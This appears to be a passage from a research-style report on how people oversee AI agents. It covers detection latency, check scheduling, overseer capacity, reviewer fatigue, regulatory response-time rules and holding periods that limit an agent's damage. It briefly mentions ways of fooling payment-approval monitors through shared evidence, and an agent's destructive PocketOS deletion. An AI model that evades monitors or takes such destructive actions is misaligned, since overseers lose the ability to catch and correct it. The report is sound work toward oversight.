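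Mandiant attributes the rise largely to a group of long intrusions in which attackers stayed in network-edge devices, which typically lack standard monitoring records. A median of this kind goes up when investigators uncover more long-hidden intrusions, even if new ones are found as fast as before. Similarly, companies that begin auditing their AI agents more thoroughly may see their average detection latency rise in the first year simply because they are finding old errors.

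Intruders also try to hide, unlike most malfunctioning agents, so the 14-day figure doesn't indicate how long an agent's error will last. The more useful finding is that dwell time was longest where monitoring records were sparsest.

### What agent logs could measure now

The most useful measure that existing logs nearly support is the time from an agent's first wrong action to the user's first objection. Logs like those in SWE-chat contain users' messages and the agent's actions, and they link sessions to the code eventually saved. Leith's tools can trace a piece of code back to the instruction or discovery that led to it. But neither the logs nor the tools link an objection to the action that caused it.

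Each correction would need one extra field: the identifier of the earliest wrong action. Then:

time to objection = time of the objection − time of the earliest wrong action

In the billing example, the overseer notices the wrong refunds after 300 seconds. Suppose she objects at once. An analyst without the extra field might match her message to the most recent refund, which went out two seconds earlier, and record a response time of two seconds. If the field identified the first wrong refund, the analyst would calculate the correct time of 300 seconds.

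The result is an upper limit on detection latency, because a person notices an error before typing a message about it. The difference will usually be small for a short objection, but it may be several minutes if the person investigates before writing.

Either the overseer or someone who reads the log later could fill in the field. The overseer would click on the first step that looks wrong, but is likely to choose the step where the problem became visible, which may come well after the error began. Companies should therefore have a second reader check a sample of the entries.

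Even a complete set of entries would cover only errors that somebody found. A company can also audit a random sample of runs in which nobody objected and give any errors it finds the same identifier. Those errors would enter the survival curve as censored times, measured from the first wrong action to the start of the audit.

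## How often to check and how many agents one person can oversee

An overseer who has other work, or several agents, has to decide how often to look at each one. Frequent checks shorten the detection latency but take up her time. Reliability engineers face the same trade-off when they schedule inspections of railway tracks, drains and factories, as Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Users Check?*

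### The interval that costs least

Suppose each check costs c, errors begin at random at rate λ, and each error causes losses at rate h until someone catches it. The overseer checks at a fixed interval τ, and for now we assume each check finds every error present.

The checks cost c/τ per hour. An error is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, so it lasts τ/2 on average and costs hτ/2. With λ errors per hour, the total is:

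cost per hour = c/τ + λhτ/2

The cost is lowest where its derivative, −c/τ² + λh/2, equals zero:

best interval = √(2c / (λh))

Suppose a check costs $2 of the overseer's time, the agent makes an error once every 50 hours on average, and an uncaught error costs $200 an hour. Then λh is 0.02 × 200 = 4, and the best interval is √(4/4), or one hour.

| Interval | Checks, per hour | Losses, per hour | Total |
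|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $8.00 | $0.50 | $8.50 |
| 30 minutes | $4.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| 1 hour | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 hours | $1.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| 4 hours | $0.50 | $8.00 | $8.50 |

An interval twice or half the ideal length adds only 25 percent to the cost, which helps because overseers rarely know the error rate well. The square root also means the interval should change less than the risk does. If the agent became 100 times more reliable, the best interval would grow only tenfold, to ten hours.

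The formula minimises an average cost and ignores deadlines. The billing overseer opens her refund ledger every eight minutes. Evidence of an error appears after 60 seconds, diagnosis and stopping take another 150, and the larger account is empty after 600. She therefore has to see the evidence within 390 seconds of its appearing. With eight minutes between checks, she would see it too late in about 19 percent of cases. To meet the deadline every time, she would have to open the ledger at least every six and a half minutes, even if the formula gave a longer interval.

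### Checks that miss errors

People often look at an error without recognising it. Let d be the probability that a check finds an error that is present. If every check has the same chance, whatever happened at the earlier ones, finding the error takes an average of 1/d checks. The first check comes τ/2 after the error begins, on average, and each later one adds τ:

mean delay = τ/2 + τ(1/d − 1) = τ(1/d − 1/2)

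At d = 0.4, close to the 39 percent of silent defects that people fixed in the coding experiment, the mean delay is 2τ, four times the delay with perfect checks. In the example, hourly checks would let an error run for two hours on average, and the total cost would rise from $4 to $10 an hour. Checking every 30 minutes, which is now the best interval, would reduce the cost only to $8 an hour.

The assumption that checks are independent is doubtful. People in the coding experiment, for example, often repeated generic tests that could not expose the defect. Wang, Wen and colleagues give the general rule for two checks:

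P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

When two checks use the same information, the second is expected to miss a much larger share of the errors that got past the first than of errors in general. In a study of software that approves payments, every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence that the monitors shared.

Suppose half of an agent's errors are easy to find, with a 70 percent chance of discovery at each check, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. The first check finds 40 percent of errors on average. Most of the remaining errors are hard to find, so the second check finds only 25 percent of the remainder. After five checks, 30 percent of all errors are still undiscovered, compared with 8 percent if every error had a 40 percent chance of discovery at each check. The mean delay is 5.2τ instead of 2τ, where τ is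 the time between checks.

An overseer can reduce this problem by looking at something different each time, such as the ledger's total at one check and a few individual customers at the next. Dependence between checks can also help her, because wrong refunds pile up and she may have more evidence at a later check than at an earlier one.

### Choosing when to confirm an agent's steps

Zhou and colleagues studied the same trade-off for agents that work through a sequence of steps. They began by watching eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the agent's work. When a result looked wrong, people usually read the record from the beginning to find the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid that step and everything after it.

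The model assigns a time to each part of this routine and a probability of success to each step. It then works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time. Suppose an agent takes 20 seconds per step and gets the second of eight steps wrong. If the user checks only at the end, the agent needs 140 seconds to redo seven steps. A check after step 4 would reduce this to 60 seconds for three steps. If the first error came at step 8, however, the extra check would take time without reducing the number of steps to redo.

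Forty-eight people tested the model with a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did all three kinds of task both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5 percent. Completion time fell by about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5 percent when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the checkpoints, and seven preferred the single check at the end.

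The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, and the comparison appears to include only those six. At the model's assumed success rates of 87.5 to 93 percent per step, an agent would complete about a third of these tasks without error. Checkpoints would only slow those runs down. The saving would be even smaller with a more reliable agent.

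The agent's own work took up 78 percent of completion time, so completion time also doesn't measure how much time a person has to spend. Someone who wants to do something else while the agent runs would have to come back for every checkpoint, and might prefer a slower task with one interruption.

The model also assumes that users are always right when they confirm a step. In the initial study, people missed an error in five of 40 trials. If a user approves a faulty step, the model treats everything up to that point as correct, so a later search for the error would start in the wrong place. The model also counts only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other factors, such as money and risk, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is.

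Many organisations already keep the intervals between checks short. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Neglect time and fan-out

The usual estimate of how many machines one person can manage comes from research on robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of it is thinking and therefore hard to time.) The number of robots that one person can operate is called the fan-out:

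fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an AI agent works acceptably for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the fan-out is 25 / 5 = 5. The overseer can attend to four other agents before she has to return to the first.

This result is an upper limit, because it assumes that the agents need her in perfect rotation and that extra agents don't make each interaction longer. In practice, she must also work out which agent needs help and catch up on what it has been doing. Olsen and Goodrich think that catching up is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. Software can choose the next robot for the operator, but it may choose badly. In their example, a security system that ranks its cameras by movement keeps showing the guard the trees in the parking lot during a wind storm.

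Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula for people who control several unmanned aircraft. An aircraft may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one (queue wait), or because the operator has not realised that it needs attention (awareness wait):

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queue wait + awareness wait) + 1

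With a queue wait of two minutes and an awareness wait of three, the overseer in the example can manage 20 / (5 + 2 + 3) + 1 = 3 agents instead of five. Cummings and Mitchell found that awareness waits alone reduced capacity by 36 percent, even in a highly automated system that involved the operator only in exceptional cases.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood did the calculation in reverse, measuring how many robots people could operate and using the result to calculate the interaction effort. If an overseer can keep only three of these agents working well, each one takes up 20 / (3 − 1) = 10 minutes of her time per cycle, twice as long as she spends conversing with it.

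Neglect time is harder to use for AI agents because they can fail silently. The simple robot that Olsen and Goodrich describe stops when it reaches an obstacle, so its operator can see that the neglect time is over. A billing agent that starts issuing wrong refunds keeps running, and its overseer checks on it when she thinks it may need her. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator believes it can. In a test of this model, the two most common formulas for fan-out both overestimated it. The further operators' beliefs were from the actual time, the further their performance fell below the robots' potential.

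Suppose the overseer believes her agents can work alone for 40 minutes, when the true figure is 20. By the ordinary formula, she could oversee (40 + 5) / 5 = 9 agents. But each agent's work would be unacceptable for 20 minutes of every 45-minute cycle, so at any moment about four of the nine would be doing unacceptable work. If she believed they could work alone for only 10 minutes, she would check too often and have time for only three agents.

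### Delay near full load

The fan-out formulas use a fixed waiting time, but the actual wait depends on how busy the overseer is. Suppose each agent raises an alert at random times, once every 100 minutes on average, and each alert takes five minutes to handle on average. The agents continue working while their alerts wait. Each agent then takes up 5 percent of the overseer's time, and 20 agents would take up all of it.

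Let s be the average handling time and ρ the load, which is the share of her time that alerts take up. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where handling times vary widely around their average, an alert waits for:

average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

| Agents | Load | Average wait before the overseer opens an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 45 minutes |
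| 19 | 95% | 95 minutes |

With 20 agents, the queue would keep growing. The wait climbs steeply as the overseer gets busier because random alerts sometimes arrive close together. An overseer busy half the time clears the backlog in the next quiet spell, but one busy 95 percent of the time has only three spare minutes an hour to catch up.

Adding the nineteenth agent raises the average wait for every agent's alerts by 50 minutes, from 45 to 95. A billing agent that issues a wrong refund every two seconds would issue 1,350 of them during the shorter wait and 2,850 during the longer one. The overseer could take the most urgent alerts first, if she can recognise them without opening them all, but the others would then wait longer.

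Real queues will not match these numbers exactly. If every alert took exactly five minutes, the waits would be half as long, though they would rise just as steeply. If agents paused until the overseer answered, the queue could not grow forever because waiting agents would raise no new alerts, but they would lose working time. In any of these cases, small reductions in the overseer's workload matter most when the overseer is nearly overloaded. With 18 agents, removing one alert in ten would cut the average wait from 45 to 21 minutes.

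### How much work needs review

One way to reduce the load is to review only the work that is most likely to be wrong. How well this works depends on whether anything distinguishes the agent's wrong answers from its right ones. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system also stated how confident it was. A simple policy accepted answers above a chosen level of confidence and sent the rest to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

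reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

Without human review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the half of the questions used to set the policy, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To qualify for the same target of 76 percent reliability on the other half, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of its answers and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6 percent. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84 percent of its accepted answers were correct, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4.

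The difference could matter a great deal to a busy reviewer. If 30 cases arrive each hour and each review takes five minutes, reviewing GPT-5.4's share would take 98 percent of one reviewer's time, and reviewing Sonnet 5's would take 74 percent. The queue formula then gives an average wait of about four hours with GPT-5.4 and 14 minutes with Sonnet 5, although the two systems are equally accurate on their own.

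Chatrath and colleagues warn that the share of cases sent to review is a noisy measure at any single target. Systems tend to state the same few levels of confidence, so the policy often has to send more cases to review than the target requires. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed review for 61.9 percent of cases and MiniMax-M3 for 33.9 percent, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether it was right.

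A bigger weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of them right. They also calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify: 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4, which needs more review, therefore also depends more on the reviewers staying careful.

### Verification fatigue

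Reviewers may become less careful when they have too much to check. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through.

The largest 2026 dataset on this comes from public software projects. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents, totaling 11,429 reviews over about seven months. They compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half, and the first tenth with the last.

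| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (halves) | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Changes requested (halves) | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review (tenths) | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from submission to review (halves) | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

In January 2025 reviewers approved agents' code changes less often than changes by people in the same projects, but by June they approved agents' changes more often, by about ten percentage points. The code changes had not become smaller, and reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

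Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to approving agents' work and examined it less closely. The longer delay is consistent with a growing backlog, but it includes the time before the reviewer opened the change, so it does not measure how long reviewers spent reading.

The case for habituation is weaker than Yu and colleagues suggest. The agents received updates during 2025, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The pattern they emphasize, that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, would appear even if everyone read as carefully as before, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to know how many defects the reviewers missed, and the data do not include that.

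Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' access to files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions had been approved automatically, for example because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything. Reviewing each action instead could mean hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31 cases the request did not give the user enough information to judge it. For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. These counts of reported problems do not measure how often such problems occur.

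Companies can look for signs of fatigue in their own records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether review time doesn't rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. Either could also mean reviewers have become more efficient. Planting an occasional harmless error is a more direct test, because the share reviewers find is an estimate of d. If d fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the mean delay would grow from two checking intervals to four and a half, even if the overseer checked just as often.

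## How safety rules use human response times

When only a person can prevent an accident, regulators have to decide how fast they can expect that person to act. Regulators of nuclear plants, airliners, automated cars and stock markets have settled this in different ways. Their rules were not written for AI agents, but they show what happens when a measured or assumed response time becomes a requirement.

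### Nuclear power: time available and time required

Some American reactors rely on staff to protect equipment by hand after a fire, for instance by reopening a valve that the fire closed. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* is NRC's 2007 guide for its own staff on when to accept such a plan. The plant first calculates the time available after the cue to act. A crew then carries out the action as realistically as possible to show how long it takes, including diagnosis, fetching tools, walking to the valve and checking that it has opened.

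An action is "feasible" if people can complete it in the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It is "reliable" only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate.

A demonstration leaves out much of what slows people down in a real fire, such as smoke, fire hoses across the floor, a stiff handwheel, or a key worker who is at the far end of the plant. The NRC therefore wants more time to be available than the demonstration took, and in 2004 an expert panel suggested twice as much. The NRC later dropped the plan to write a fixed margin into its rules, and the guide treats the factor of two as an illustration, not a requirement.

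In an invented example, a plant will lose a safety function 35 minutes after a fire starts unless someone reopens a valve. The first cue appears after 5 minutes. The median crew takes 10 minutes to work out what to do, and reaching and opening the valve takes another 5.

time available = 35 − 5 = 30 minutes

time required = 10 + 5 = 15 minutes

margin = (30 − 15) / 15 = 100 percent

The plan has exactly the panel's factor of two. But the calculation uses the median crew, so it does not show how many crews would be too slow. For that, analysts need a survival curve, with the crew's decision to act as the event. One method for producing it, which Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes, is called HCR/ORE, after the simulator experiments with reactor operators behind it. It usually assumes that response times are lognormal:

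P(no response by t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t / T½) / σ)

T½ is the median response time, σ describes how much response times vary, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The crew in the example has 25 minutes to decide because it needs the last 5 minutes to operate the valve.

| Minutes since the cue | No response yet, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
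| 15 | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 22% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 6% | 15% |

With the same 100 percent margin, the crew would be too late once in a thousand fires if response times vary little and about once in seven if they vary a lot. A margin stated as a multiple of the typical time therefore does not ensure that any particular percentage of responses will be in time. The curve also assumes that every crew eventually responds, so analysts have to allow separately for a crew that misreads the cue and never takes the right action.

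If people cannot act in time, the plant needs another form of protection. When a crew fails a later demonstration, the NRC expects the plant to fix the cause or switch to protection such as fire barriers with automatic detection and sprinklers. ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American standard for reactor design, applies the same reasoning in advance. It sets the minimum time a design must allow before engineers may count on an operator's action, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. These times are deliberately longer than operators should need.

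The NRC has also limited which operator actions can count as a backup for digital safety systems. When it drafted its 2014 guidance on the subject, some commenters asked it to accept actions outside the main control room or outside the emergency procedures, and it refused.

### Aviation: the immediate response

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down when the plane seems to be flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS adjusts the trim, the setting of the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Pilots could reverse each movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. To stop it for good, they had to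 use two cutout switches elsewhere in the cockpit.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, examined how Boeing had assessed this failure. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise that the trim was moving on its own, counteract it with the normal controls, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the control column, and follow the procedure they had memorised. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed these assumptions.

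After investigating the crashes, a US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that the guidance implied that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing nevertheless classified the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", which meant less demanding safety requirements. It had tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. In the real failures, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to interpret several symptoms that pointed to different procedures.

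Three airline crews faced this failure. The crew that flew the Indonesian plane the day before it crashed countered several nose-down movements, realised that the trim was moving by itself, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The plane's next crew countered more than 20 movements in about six minutes but never stopped the system. In Ethiopia, the captain first corrected the trim about 12 seconds after MCAS began to move it. The crew apparently used the cutout switches after the second movement, but the plane was still out of trim and hard to hold level. The electric trim seems to have been back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS moved the trim again.

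All three crews reacted to their plane's movement. They differed mainly in whether and when they worked out what was causing it, and a single assumed reaction time does not show that step.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included reassessing the 737 MAX and other airliners with all the likely alerts present, developing validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and requiring displays that show which action to take first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

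The regulators' first change relied even more on pilots. Nine days after the Indonesian crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual describe the failure in more detail and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. After the second crash, four months later, regulators around the world grounded the plane.

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, with software changes that made a fast pilot response much less important. MCAS now compares two sensors and shuts down if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the trim beyond the point where pilots can control the plane with the column alone. The FAA also required new pilot training. A month later, Congress passed a law under which the FAA must require manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant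 design changes.

### Driving: ten seconds, then a stop

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on motorways and similar roads. The driver may do something else but must be ready to take over. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what happens when the car needs the driver back:

- The car issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving.
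- It makes the warning more insistent after four seconds at most.
- If the driver has still not taken over, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at that rate of braking. If the driver doesn't respond to the demand, the car therefore takes at least 19 seconds and 524 metres to stop. For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds.

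Ten seconds is well above the average take-over time in experiments, but the regulation does not state what share of drivers that limit should cover. In the earlier example of young drivers who were reading, about one in a hundred would need almost ten seconds or more. Older, sleepier or less practised drivers could easily take longer, so the automatic stop is needed.

The car must also check that the driver is available to respond. Unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have shown this in the past 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning. If the driver has not reacted after 15 seconds, the car issues a transition demand. If a driver fell asleep at 130 kilometres an hour and the car used both intervals in full, it would stop about 64 seconds after the last sign that the driver was available.

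Suddenly grabbing the wheel does not necessarily give the driver control. During a transition demand, the force needed to override the steering depends partly on whether the driver is looking at the road or mirrors. The ten-second wait does not apply to every emergency. The car must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, and it may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. According to the United Nations text, the system may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements after such a failure, so the fallback is least reliable when the equipment it depends on has broken.

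When the regulation entered into force in January 2021, it allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour. A revision adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 and allowed automatic lane changes. The ten-second minimum stayed the same, although a car travels more than twice as far in that time at the higher speed. The June 2025 amendment dealt mainly with where cars and heavy vehicles may change lanes.

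In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. A related amendment would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from Regulation 157.

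The new rules may still need work on what happens when a driver does not respond. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed an addition (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The system would have to stop handing over control and bring the vehicle to a safe state if the user is not suitably engaged when the transition time runs out.

### Financial markets: limits that do not wait

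US stock market rules do not rely on people to respond in the first moments of a failure. The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers' systems to check every order before it reaches an exchange. The systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 showed the difference between a limit that blocks orders and one that works only if staff notice it has been exceeded.

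As a second layer of protection, exchanges pause trading in a single share when its price moves too far too fast. Under rules the SEC approved in 2012, a large company's shares can normally trade only within 5 percent of their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. When the best offers to buy or sell get stuck at one of these limits, trading in the share stops for at least five minutes unless the market corrects itself within 15 seconds.

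A third rule stops all trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. If the index falls 20 percent, the market closes until the next day. The 7 percent pause took effect on four days in March 2020.

Fifteen seconds is too short for most people to diagnose a problem, though other trading programs may react in that time. The pause that follows gives people time to look for an error and cancel orders while prices stand still.

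Automatic limits also have drawbacks. A halt stops everyone from trading, including people who urgently need to sell, and a limit set too low will reject legitimate orders. People still have to choose the thresholds, so human judgement matters, but they use it before a failure, when they have time to think.

### Whose response, how slow, and what if it never comes

| Rule | Whose response it assumes | How slow a response it allows for | If nobody responds |
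|---|---|---|---|
| NRC fire guidance | Trained plant staff | Longer than the demonstrated time, with no set percentile | The harm occurs unless the plant has other protection |
| Original 737 MAX assessment | Trained airline pilots | "Immediate" action, with no allowance for slow pilots | MCAS pushes the nose down again |
| UN Regulation 157 | A driver the car has judged available | At least ten seconds in most cases, with no set percentile | The car stops itself |
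| US market limits and halts | Nobody's | Any delay, up to a preset limit | The order is rejected or trading pauses |

None of the three rules that involve a person states what percentage of people should be fast enough. The last column probably matters more than that percentage, because an error of a few seconds in the assumed response time is far less dangerous in a car that stops by itself than in a plane whose software repeats the wrong action. A precise percentile is most needed where there is no fallback, as with the valve in the nuclear example.

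### Alerted and trained subjects

Critics often object that assumed response times come from people who were expecting trouble. A nuclear crew demonstrating an action is waiting for the cue. Boeing's pilots were in the simulator to judge a trim failure, and many drivers in take-over experiments had already practised. Someone caught by surprise will usually be slower and may take a different action.

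The nuclear industry allows for slower responses in real fires by doubling the times measured in demonstrations. This is simple, but experts chose the factor of two by judgement, not by comparing the two sets of times. The same factor would not have been enough for the 737 MAX, because doubling the assumed four-second response gives eight seconds, and Boeing's test pilot took more than ten.

The NTSB proposes making the tests more like real failures. Tests that included every alert would have exposed a serious weakness in Boeing's assessment. But pilots in a simulator test know that something is about to fail, so realistic tests can reproduce confusion more easily than surprise.

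Regulation 157 deals with the problem by requiring the car to monitor the actual driver and stop if the driver does not respond. Evidence from ordinary drivers could improve the ten-second figure. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed requiring manufacturers to report critical incidents with lane-keeping systems and authorities to share the reports within 14 days (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). These reports would cover people who were not expecting a test, but would leave out most successful take-overs.

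More time and better tests do not solve the problem of silent failures, which give no warning. The NRC counts the time available from a cue, and a car issues a transition demand only after detecting a reason to. If an instrument gives a false but normal reading, or the car does not detect that it has misjudged the road, the response period does not begin, so making it longer does not help. Market limits avoid part of this problem because they depend on an order's size and price and do not need to detect a mistake. But wrong orders of ordinary size and price pass these checks until the total reaches a limit.

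## Setting limits for agents that act faster than their overseers

Most companies that run AI agents have no rule on how quickly a person must be able to step in. So they must decide how much damage they can accept before the overseer stops the agent, and restrict the agent so that it cannot do more. To do this, they need to estimate exposure, which is the number or cost of the wrong actions the agent completes before it stops.

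### Calculating exposure

For an agent that repeats one mistake at a steady pace:

exposure = action rate × time to stop × harm per action

The billing agent issues a wrong refund every two seconds, and its overseer takes 450 seconds to stop it. If each wrong refund costs $50, the exposure is 0.5 × 450 × $50 = $11,250. An agent ten times as fast would lose ten times as much in the same 450 seconds. The overseer is unlikely to become ten times as fast, so most of the reduction in exposure has to come from limiting the agent's action rate and the harm per action.

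The formula is no use when a single action does all the damage, as in the PocketOS deletion.

It also underestimates errors that spread. Suppose one corrupted customer record causes errors in others, and the number of corrupted records doubles every minute until someone stops the agent. After 450 seconds, about 181 records are corrupted. Stopping the agent a minute earlier would halve that number.

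When a loss has a ceiling, stopping the agent sooner doesn't reduce the loss if the ceiling has already been reached. If the refund account can pay only 60 refunds, it is empty after 120 seconds, so cutting the time to stop from 450 seconds to 200 would not prevent any refunds. It would only shorten the period in which the company's other payments fail.

Multiplying an agent's average action rate by its overseer's average time to stop it can also mislead, because the agent may work fastest when the overseer is slowest. Suppose half of an agent's errors happen by day, when it acts once every ten seconds and the overseer needs 100 seconds to stop it. The other half happen at night, when it acts once a second and the overseer needs 600 seconds. The true average is 305 wrong actions per error, but multiplying the averages gives only 193.

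### A faster overseer, a slower agent or a delay

The company could train the overseer to notice the evidence in half the time, slow the agent down, or add a holding period. A holding period is a delay before an agent's decision takes effect, during which someone can cancel the decision.

| Change | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|
| None | 225 |
| Overseer notices the evidence in 120 seconds instead of 240 | 165 |
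| Agent issues one refund every 20 seconds | 22 |
| Every refund waits ten minutes before the money moves | 0 |

Halving the time a person takes to notice the error would be a remarkable improvement, but it would prevent only 60 refunds. With the ten-minute hold, all 225 refunds are still waiting when the agent stops at 450 seconds, whereas a five-minute hold would let 75 through. Stopping the agent must also cancel the queued refunds, or they will go out anyway.

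The last two results assume that the evidence still appears after 60 seconds, but that depends on the kind of evidence. If it is an odd total that stands out only after 30 wrong refunds, the slower agent takes ten minutes to produce it, and 49 refunds go out instead of 22. If it is a customer's question about an unexpected refund, it cannot arrive until the hold expires. The overseer then starts ten minutes later than before, and all 225 refunds go out. A holding period therefore needs a display of the waiting actions where the overseer will look.

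The delays also differ. At one refund every 20 seconds, work the agent could do in an hour takes ten hours, whereas the hold makes each customer wait only ten minutes longer. But some actions cannot wait even ten minutes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, gives the example of isolating a computer that is leaking data.

### How long a holding period must be

The overseer took 450 seconds on one occasion, and on another day she might take twice as long. Suppose 450 seconds is her median, and her times are lognormal with σ = 0.6, the middle value in the nuclear example. A ten-minute hold is then too short in 32 percent of failures. The hold still greatly reduces the average number of wrong refunds, from 269 to 53, but not to the zero shown in the table.

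To choose the length, the company first decides what share of failures, p, it can tolerate reaching customers. It then needs a survival curve like the one for detection, but with the stop as the event. If u is the undetected share and F(H) is the share of the other failures that are still running after a hold of length H, the hold is long enough when:

u + (1 − u) × F(H) ≤ p

With a tolerance of 5 percent and the same spread of times, the results are:

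| Undetected share | Holding period needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 minutes |
| 2% | 23 minutes |
| 4% | 30 minutes |
| 4.9% | 47 minutes |
| 5% or more | No delay is long enough |

Waiting longer helps only with errors that somebody will eventually find. In the experiments with the coding agent and the web agent, people missed roughly half of the silent defects and wrong answers. A company whose overseers do no better cannot reach 5 percent, however long the delay. It has to improve detection, restrict what the agent can do, or keep the agent away from that task.

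The company would need to plant 59 errors to show with 95 percent confidence that less than 5 percent of errors go undetected, even if overseers found every planted one. The planted errors would also have to resemble the real ones.

### Matching the limit to the action

Delays, reviews and monitoring all cost something, so a company has to choose where to use them. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers a way to choose. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, and the report's authors include people from OpenAI and Microsoft. By real-time failure detection they mean software that watches an agent at work and either halts it or calls in a person. They give examples of what makes this more or less necessary:

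| Factor | More necessary | Less necessary |
|---|---|---|
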